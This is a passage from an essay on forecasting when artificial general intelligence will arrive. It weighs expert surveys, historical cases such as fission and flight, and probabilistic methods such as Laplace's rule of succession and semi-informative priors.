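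The milestone can also change when people repeat the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2047 forecast is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is far harder. Anyone who relied on the review would attach that date to the easier milestone.

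### The condition in the panel's dates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

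The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. When asked to assume that this happens and forecast the year, the experts gave a median of 2050 and the superforecasters 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It would be that only if they were certain of AGI before 2100. They think there is a 20% chance that it won't have happened by then, so each probability that assumes success has to be multiplied by 0.8:

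| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 or 2058 if it rises at a constant rate. So the condition makes the headline date seven or eight years earlier. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is likewise 40%, not 50%. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year.

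The experts' overall figures are close to what a constant yearly chance of about 2.2% would produce. McCarthy's even bet on this century, made in 2007, required a yearly chance of about 0.75%, so the typical expert on the panel now puts the chance at nearly three times that.

The panel's milestone is easier than AI Impacts' in several ways, because it excludes physical work and the machine can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person. Yet the panel's overall median is about fifteen years later than the 2042 forecast in the latest AI Impacts survey. Part of the difference may be that the panelists have to agree that AGI exists, which could take years after it does. It also seems that who is asked and how the question is worded can affect the forecast more than how much the machine has to do.

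The same panel's answers to another question are hard to reconcile with its AGI dates. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in the first round, in 2025, experts gave an average 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Most people would consider such a system close to AGI, but the experts' later answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few large probabilities can raise an average above the median, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Panelists also had to divide their probability among a few given scenarios, and people tend to assign a substantial share to every option on a list. A commenter on the post argued that the institute had misreported the answers to the scenario question.

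The panel's dates may be too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the April and May 2026 round expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters who underestimate progress on a test may also underestimate progress towards AGI, although AGI depends on much besides the skills the test covers.

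### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Such rates are normal for a mailing this large, but they leave the views of most researchers unknown. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks had not bothered to open the invitation. Researchers who think machine intelligence is a silly topic might also have ignored it, in which case the published dates would be too early. AI Impacts found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it couldn't check whether people who didn't reply held different opinions from those who did.

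Another gap in the sample probably has the opposite effect. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI speeds up its own development. If that difference holds more widely, a survey with more company staff would have produced earlier dates. It isn't clear that it would have been more accurate, because company staff know more about the newest systems but also have money and careers invested in rapid progress.

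In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so a change in who replies could move the median by several years without anyone changing their mind.

### Too early, or too confident?

"By 2100" is hard to call optimistic, if that means too early. It is later than the panel's median, with or without the condition, and later than the median for tasks in all four AI Impacts surveys. Only the medians for full automation of labour in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are later than 2100. These forecasters could all be wrong, but anyone who thinks 2100 is too early is now disagreeing with most of the people who have given a date.

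Whether the forecast is too confident depends on the probability attached to it. A 60% chance by 2100 is lower than the panel's estimate, and 80% is about equal to it. Someone who says 95% needs a reason to discount the researchers who expect a longer wait. In Adamczewski's combined results, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 25% chance by 2103. On the question about occupations, the answers for 2100 form large groups near 0% and near 100%, so hardly anyone gave an answer close to the average of about 50%.

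Some of the doubt comes from the milestones, since a single task or occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay them. War or some other disaster could also halt research for decades. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore such disruption in their answers about tasks, so a forecaster has to lower the survey's figure a little to estimate the actual odds.

Other doubts are about whether AI will keep improving. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Its author is much more bullish than the panel, but he still lists ways progress could stall. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less material to learn from. It might need a kind of continuous learning that notes and scratchpads can't replace, or computing power might run short from about 2028. His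 main reason for allowing for dates after 2045 is that he may be fundamentally wrong about everything. He also wants to leave room for the view of well-informed people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

Few researchers think that AGI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that only four of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 said AGI can't be built. Another 23 said it already exists, and 45 expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The sample is small, and this looser definition makes early dates more likely.

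Of the same 103 researchers, 54 said that AGI requires a fundamental discovery. At least 19 of them must also have said that AGI is already here or less than five years away. McCarthy thought that nobody can know when AGI will arrive if the discovery is still missing.

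## Why are breakthroughs hard to date in advance?

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought he could prove that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. If his proof covers dates, McCarthy's five to five hundred years is a matter of logic, and no further evidence will narrow it. Popper gave the proof in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The book attacks what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its future course. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

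1. The growth of human knowledge affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. A scientific theory of history that yields predictions is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As Mises Wire, an American libertarian site, explains his reasoning, anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it wouldn't be future knowledge.

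Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *After Virtue* (1981), he illustrated the argument with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel later, because describing it was already inventing it.

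A forecaster with no idea of a wheel could still have predicted that within ten years two people would be able to move a boulder that then took twenty, because that prediction describes a job and leaves the invention open. Mathematicians often make predictions of this kind. A conjecture states exactly what someone has to prove, so a mathematician can bet on a proof by 2050 without knowing how it will go. Forecasts of machine intelligence are similar, since their milestones describe what machines will do and not how they will do it.

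The two arguments rule out making a timeline by listing the missing ideas and adding up the time each will take, because anyone who could write the full list would already have the ideas. They don't rule out timelines made in other ways.

Popper's critics mostly objected to something other than step 2. The American Marxist George Novack replied in *Understanding History* that foresight is the practical purpose of all science, and complained that Popper dismissed it as wishful thinking when the subject was society. That explains why people want such predictions, but it doesn't show that step 2 is wrong. Mises Wire, from the other end of politics, does question step 2. Step 3 is also too broad. Demographers can forecast well how many people will turn twenty in 2040, because that number hardly depends on future discoveries. Machine intelligence is at the opposite extreme if McCarthy was right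 that it needs new ideas.

### Rutherford, Szilard and uranium

Forecasting a date is logically possible, but even leading experts have got dates badly wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms held enormous energy. Nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining nuclear reaction under a Chicago grandstand, as Wattenberg (1993) recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*.

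Rutherford had good reasons to doubt that atoms could be a practical source of energy. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei in two by firing protons at them with a machine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of what scientists expected from atomic energy, reports that each split released about 17 million electron volts, or 17 times the energy of a one-million-volt proton, but that only one proton in a hundred million hit its target. At that rate, experimenters had to put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

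The optimists had the same machines in mind. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, called releasing atomic energy "purely a matter of marksmanship", but a thousandfold improvement in aim would still have left him short by a factor of thousands. Badash and colleagues found that all the optimistic claims of the period assumed better versions of known processes.

Fission eventually made it possible to release nuclear energy on a large scale. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and these split more nuclei. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a self-sustaining reaction doesn't need an aimed beam. Rutherford understood the difficulties of proton beams better than almost anyone, but those difficulties had no bearing on when fission would arrive. Experts know what is hard about the approach they are using, but a different approach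 may succeed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while considering Rutherford's remark. By his account, he was crossing a London street at the time. The idea is traditionally dated to 12 September 1933, the day after Rutherford's speech, though historians dispute the timing. The reaction required an element that would emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any such element.

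On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that most of the patent describes a device that wouldn't have worked. One scheme used beryllium in a reaction that consumes energy. Others relied on clusters of two or four neutrons, which nobody had shown to exist. Uranium appeared only as a possible source of X-rays. Wellerstein thinks people could reasonably have dismissed the patent at the time, because it lacked the essential component.

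Even Szilard couldn't have known in advance how far he was from a working reactor. That depended on whether any element could sustain a chain reaction, which nobody had measured. After the discovery of fission, physicists still had to find out how many neutrons it released. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that many of them had hoped there would be too few for a chain reaction. If there had been too few, uranium would have been a dead end and Szilard's idea might still have no use.

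By then, several laboratories had been producing fission for years without noticing. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and seemed to have made new elements heavier than uranium, when in fact they were splitting it. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of these, which they had taken for radium, was barium, an element not much more than half as heavy as uranium. Badash and colleagues say that no scientist had been prepared to believe an atom could break into large pieces. (The German chemist Ida Noddack had in fact suggested it in 1934, but hardly anyone took her up on it.)

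In the mid-1930s, nuclear physics looked stuck to anyone hoping for atomic energy. Niels Bohr, one of the leading nuclear physicists, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Fission was discovered less than three years later. Physicists would have said much the same if the field really had been stuck, so such remarks were little help in predicting when a breakthrough would come.

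### What Rutherford may have meant

Rutherford's moonshine remark is less clearly a bad forecast than its fame suggests. In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, and with those limits it was true. The version in *The Times*, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, also refers only to "these processes", meaning the proton experiments.

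Backreaction also reports a more dramatic reading by the historian of science John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release atomic energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this reading. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace, a fear that Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also emphasises. Around 1930 he approached a senior British defence official to suggest that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country.

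But he privately told an old friend not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago, and added that he slept soundly at night. He apparently wrote this around 1920, more than a decade before the discovery of the neutron, so it doesn't show what he thought in 1933. If Jenkin is right, the speech was not an honest forecast, so it shouldn't count as a failed one.

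### The Wright brothers and their rivals

Wilbur Wright's mistake is harder to explain away, though we have only his word for it. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers' gliders had disappointed them that summer, but they flew two years later. Outsiders did even worse. A 1903 *New York Times* editorial put the wait at one to ten million years, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*.

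Wright still made predictions after the shock, although he told his audience in Paris that it had made him give up all prediction. In January of the same year, he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he still expected an independent solution of the flying problem to take at least five years (Wright, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He also recalled in the letter that two years earlier, three of the Wrights' rivals in France had predicted that someone there would surpass the brothers within three months, which was much too early.

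That same month, Henri Farman flew a circular course of more than a kilometre in France. Whether this refuted Wright depends on whether Farman's flight counts as "independent". According to Dayton History Books, French belief in flying machines was at its lowest when Chanute revived it by telling people there about the Wrights' experiments.

Forecasts about the same invention were wrong in both directions within a few years. Wright was too pessimistic before anyone had flown, and his rivals in France were too optimistic after they knew flight was possible, even though that knowledge seems to remove the largest uncertainty.

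### Guessing the order

It seems easier to say which of several breakthroughs will come first than to date any of them. David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, reportedly tried this in a lecture in 1919. He spoke of three unproved conjectures:

| Conjecture | Hilbert's reported expectation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | He might live to see it | 2026, if the AI-assisted proof stands |
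| Fermat's last theorem, that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for all higher powers | The youngest listeners might see it | 1994 |
| 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental, so it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients | Nobody in the hall would see it | By 1934 |

The problems were solved in the reverse order. Hilbert, who died in 1943, lived to see the proof that was supposed to come after his whole audience had died. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, some 350 years after it was formulated (University of Oxford, 2017). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed computer checks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but mathematicians are still working to understand it.

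The story may be embellished. Wikipedia's *Hilbert's seventh problem* gives no source for the lecture and carries a warning that one is missing. But Hilbert certainly thought the problem about powers was hard. Scientific American quotes him as calling the proof "very difficult" when he included the question in his 1900 list. According to the same article, the problem of how to pack spheres most tightly, also on the list, had seemed direct, but it took almost the whole century to solve. People can tell little from a problem's statement about how far away the method for solving it is.

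The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane made a similar mistake about technology in 1924, when he expected atomic energy to come after travel to the moon. Atomic energy came first, by 27 years if we count from Fermi's reactor to the first moon landing.

Around the same time, someone predicting how atomic energy would arrive would probably have chosen fusion, the joining of light nuclei, over fission, the splitting of heavy ones. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that fusing hydrogen into helium keeps the stars hot. Two years later, the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. In 1934, before anyone had recognised fission, Rutherford and two colleagues produced fusion in the laboratory, although, as with the protons, they put in more energy than they got out.

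Fission then went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, but no power station runs on fusion yet. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Later target dates slipped too. In 2022 an experiment in California became the first to get more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to the target, but the lasers drew far more energy than that from the grid.

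Fusion researchers knew the principle from the start, but not how hard it would be to hold the hot gas together for long enough. They learned this largely by building machines that failed to do so. Forecasts put fission too late and fusion too early, in both cases because nobody knew how many obstacles remained.

### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the examples of Wright, Fermi and Rutherford to argue that AGI will arrive without a clear warning. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks the students were less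 afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, but he expects nothing to do the same for AGI, because every sign of its approach will be open to dispute until it exists.

Yudkowsky argues that a researcher who can't see how to do something is in the same state of mind fifty years before success as two years before. Progress also depends on whoever knows most, so a researcher of average knowledge will be even further behind. He adds that researchers tend to judge the difficulty of a goal by their current tools. When he asked people on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student, the most common answer was five years.

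Yudkowsky also describes a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was that programs wouldn't reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months, a paper reported up to 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote, no program had reached 80%, but much of the gap had closed and a year remained. He thinks people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about what will be impossible in ten.

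One objection to Yudkowsky's examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is that he picked them because they are surprising. People rarely repeat the story of a scientist who said that something was fifty years away and was right. A reader in a MetaFilter thread about the essay objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts support that objection. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this criticism. He grants that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years before the event, and claims only that such statements are not evidence either way about how close a breakthrough is.

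Fermi's forecast is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. Yudkowsky's essay says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, tells what is probably the same story in more detail. Asked about chain reactions, Fermi replied "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, and when pressed for a number said 10%. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the fact that a chain reaction turned out to be possible doesn't show that his estimate was wrong.

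The first comment under the essay makes the same point with a twenty-sided die. Just before the roll that comes up one, the expected wait for a one is still twenty rolls, so a forecaster who has the odds exactly right can look foolish afterwards.

### Checking beyond the famous cases

A fairer test would use everything experts said about a technology, including the dull remarks. Badash and colleagues come close to that for atomic energy. In 1914, 28 years before the first reactor, Rutherford said that controlling radioactive decay did not seem at all promising. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that atomic energy might come soon or after a century, almost the same answer as McCarthy's. According to a 1933 headline, science was ready to harness the atom, while according to one in 1934, Einstein thought the effort fruitless. Shortly before the discovery of fission, an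 official at the US National Bureau of Standards called the use of atomic energy possible but unattainable in practice.

Opinion about fission went back and forth, and it didn't grow more hopeful as the breakthrough approached. This supports Yudkowsky's view, though historians study fission because it succeeded. A similar collection of remarks about fusion would include many more from people who predicted success too soon.

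Studies of many technologies at once give a less gloomy picture. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Experts graded the list for Richard Albright's 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Costs in those fields fell steadily over a long period, which gave forecasters a trend to extend, so the result is better evidence that trends can be forecast than that breakthroughs can.

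AI Impacts looked for cases where a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its past trend. It found ten events that each brought more than a hundred years' worth of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were among the ten, so they were not the only jump of that size. Because the group searched where it suspected jumps, its count can't be used to estimate how common they are in technology as a whole.

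### When several people have the same idea

The chance of a breakthrough may depend on what came before it. Platonic Realms' *Hilbert's Problems* records that Hilbert's problem about powers was open for more than thirty years before Alexander Gelfond solved it in 1934 and Theodor Schneider independently solved it in 1935. If discoveries came purely by chance, two solutions so close together after such a long wait would be a strange coincidence. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. The usual explanation is that ideas can be found once their preconditions exist.

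Szilard's idea fits this explanation. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces it to an exchange of ideas between disciplines. Chemists in Leningrad had been studying branching chain reactions since the mid-1920s, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. Szilard put the two together in 1933 and kept his patent secret. But in 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau remarked that atomic energy would be within reach if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions of the elements at his Nobel Prize ceremony in 1935. Without Szilard, someone else would probably have had the idea within a few years.

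Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's leave out everything that only one person discovered, which makes duplication look more common than it is. They also err in the other direction, because people usually stop working on a problem once somebody else has published the answer. Neither error is easy to measure.

Preconditions don't guarantee quick success either. By 1934, physicists had neutrons and uranium, and Noddack's paper had even suggested fission, but they took four more years to discover it. That delay is still short compared with a range of five to five hundred years. A forecaster who knew a breakthrough's preconditions could raise its estimated probability once they were met, instead of keeping it constant as with rolls of a die.

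The preconditions for a breakthrough are hard to recognise beforehand. In January 1936, Bohr said that atomic energy was looking more remote. That same month Rutherford, who knew the same experiments, said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for obtaining it, if only someone could produce them using little energy.

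## What odds can be given when the missing ideas are unknown?

Even if we know nothing about the missing ideas, we know how long researchers have looked for them. AI became a research field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 they will have searched for 70 years without success. About two hundred years ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a record into a probability. His rule gives McCarthy's bet on this century a 51% chance, but most of that figure comes from an assumption about 1956 that hardly anyone would defend.

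### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's example was the sunrise. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last three days. She shouldn't be certain that it will rise tomorrow, because three days is a short record. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed daily chance of rising, and that she at first considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. She can then calculate the probability of a sunrise tomorrow by adding two imaginary days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. That gives four days out of five, or 80%.

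No year of work on machine intelligence has yet brought success. After n such years, adding the two imaginary years, one a success and one a failure, gives one success in n + 2 years, so the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). Before anyone had tried, when n was 0, the chance was 1/2.

The same method works with other starting values. If the forecaster imagines one success and c − 1 failures, the chance of success is 1/c in the first year and 1/(c + n) in the year after n real failures. A large c means she expected the problem to be hard before anyone had worked on it.

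For a longer period, she multiplies the chances of failing in each year. The chance of failing is (c + n − 1)/(c + n) next year, (c + n)/(c + n + 1) the year after, and so on. Each denominator cancels the following numerator, which leaves a short formula:

Chance of success within m years = 1 − (c + n − 1)/(c + n + m − 1)

With 70 years of failure, 74 years left in the century and Laplace's c of 2, this comes to 1 − 71/145, or 51%. Other starting values give very different answers:

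| Chance given to the first year | Within ten years | By the end of 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 30% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 17% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 3095 |

All four rows use the same 70 years of failure, so they differ only because of their starting assumptions. Someone who began with a yearly chance of 1 in 2 would now put it at 1 in 72, while someone who began with 1 in 300 would have lowered it only to 1 in 370, because she already expected a long run of failures.

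In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explains why Laplace's starting value is unreasonable for AI. That value implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year and a 91% chance that they would succeed within ten years. The ten-year chance also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, rising to 99% if attempts last a month instead of a year and falling to 83% if they last two years.

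To give even odds of success this century, we now have to assume that the field had at least a 1 in 5 chance of succeeding in its first year. In 2007, after 51 years of failure and with 93 years left, 1 in 43 was enough. A sensible person in 1956 might have given the new field a 1 in 43 chance of succeeding within a year, but 1 in 5 is much harder to believe. So anyone who takes McCarthy's side of the bet today needs evidence beyond the length of the search.

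### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson kept the formula but looked for a better starting value, and he called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability that someone holds before considering the specific evidence, and his was semi-informative because he used comparable cases to set it. His milestone was AGI, defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

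| Comparable cases | First-year chance they suggest | How informative Davidson found them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Possible technologies that research fields are trying to build now | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
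| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first row, he listed 11 major advances in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. All 11 had succeeded, so he tried to correct for leaving out the failures. The second row is a check against absurd results. Several fields are trying to build technologies that would change the world, and if each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect far more such inventions per decade than anyone does.

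He settled on about 1 in 300 and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. An estimate of 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. He estimated from the number of published papers that the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. This meant AI researchers were making more attempts per year than researchers in a typical field, which raised his estimate of the chance of success by 2036 to 8%.

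He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Computing power had grown even faster than the number of researchers, and he expected it to keep growing, so this gave 15%.

To combine the three versions, he gave each an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that had confidently expected AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other assumptions he considered extreme but defensible, the 2100 figure ranged from 5% to 35%, so all his estimates are too low for McCarthy's bet.

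Some readers reject the whole approach. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, objected that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear-cut event, so nobody can give it a sensible probability. Davidson concedes that AI research isn't a series of separate attempts, but replies that dividing the attempts more finely hardly changes the result, as long as the chance over the first few decades stays the same. That answers the worry about units, but the result still depends mostly on the chance over those first few decades, and he doesn't establish what that chance should have been.

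### What the prior leaves out

Davidson asks what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on AI. The report would include how many people worked in the field, how much computing power they used and whether they had built AGI. It would leave out what any AI system could do, how the systems worked and what researchers expected.

In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term odds too high, since the AI of the time was clearly not close to AGI. He suggested that people who could rule out AGI before a certain year should count the years up to then as failures too. When he assumed no AGI by 2025, the chance by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. That assumption has since proved correct by his definition, so his framework gives odds of roughly 4.6% for the coming decade.

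The 4.6% figure looks low now. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, after allowing for the condition in their question. The isolated woman would still give 4.6% whether language models had turned out to be useful or useless, provided researchers had spent as much on them.

Davidson meant his calculation as a starting point for people to adjust, so this doesn't show that it was wrong. To move from 4.6% to 20%, someone needs evidence that is about five times as likely if AGI is coming soon as if it isn't. The progress of the last five years could well be that strong. Test scores have risen faster than most experts forecast, which would be surprising if AGI were centuries away. How much weight this progress deserves depends on whether the same methods can produce AGI.

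### How long mathematicians take

Davidson considered mathematical conjectures the least relevant of his comparisons, but they have the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports an AI Impacts study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The group recorded when mathematicians proposed each conjecture and when, if ever, they settled it. It made the list in 2014 and updated it in 2020.

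Dropping the unsolved conjectures would have made the waits look too short, so the group used a standard method for records that include unfinished cases. They estimated the share still open at each age from the conjectures that had already been observed for that long. The results closely fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half the conjectures remain open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. On that curve, about one conjecture in eight stays open for as long as Fermat's last theorem did, and mathematicians settle nearly one in five within the 34 years that Hilbert's problem about powers took.

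The half-life corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 1 in 170. If machine intelligence needed one idea as hard to find as the proof of a typical conjecture on the list, the chance of finding it would be 6% within ten years and 35% within 74.

It's odd that a constant chance fits so well. Easy conjectures should be resolved first, leaving the hard ones, so the yearly chance should decline with age, as it does under Laplace's rule. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for this, or perhaps the list isn't good enough to show the decline.

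Bergal names several problems with the list. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the typical wait look too short. But they may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which would make the wait look too long. Recently solved conjectures are also likely to be overrepresented, and few are old enough to provide much evidence about the longest waits. It's hard to tell which of these biases is larger.

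The rate may also have changed since 2020. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A half-life measured when only people worked on conjectures may be far too long for the next decade, at least for the kinds of problems AI systems are good at.

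### Several ideas, one after another

McCarthy spoke of new ideas in the plural. Suppose that the field still needs a known number of them, that researchers can't find the second until they have the first, and that they find ideas at a constant average rate of one every ten years. A long wait then doesn't make the next idea more or less likely to arrive soon. Half of the waits would be shorter than seven years, and 37% would be longer than ten.

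The total wait for all the ideas follows the Erlang distribution, a type of Gamma distribution that describes the time until a given number of random events have happened. The chance of finding three ideas within ten years is the same as the chance that a field with an unlimited supply of ideas would find at least three in that time. At an average of one idea per ten years, there is a 37% chance of finding none, 37% of finding exactly one and 18% of finding exactly two, which leaves 8% for three or more.

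The results for one, three and ten missing ideas are as follows. The last row gives the three cases equal weight.

| Missing ideas | One per 10 years: within 10 years | One per 10 years: within 74 years | One per 50 years: within 10 years | One per 50 years: within 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Over 99% | 18% | 77% |
| 3 | 8% | 98% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10 | About 0% | 21% | About 0% | About 0% |
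| Equal weight | 24% | 73% | 6% | 32% |

At the faster rate, someone who isn't sure whether one idea or three are missing can still be almost certain of machine intelligence this century, because 74 years leaves time to find three ideas even with a run of bad luck. She can't say much about the next decade, because the odds are 63% if one idea is missing and 8% if three are. This is how McCarthy could bet on the century while refusing to name a date.

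This works only if ideas arrive fast enough. If one arrives every fifty years, the outcome within a century is uncertain too, and the blended chance of 32% makes McCarthy's bet a poor one. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Someone who thinks both equally likely gets a 15% chance within ten years and a 52% chance within 74 years, which happens to be close to what Laplace's rule gives.

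These figures are all based on the assumption that at least one idea is missing, so anyone who thinks current methods might be enough should give higher odds.

### Changing the assumptions

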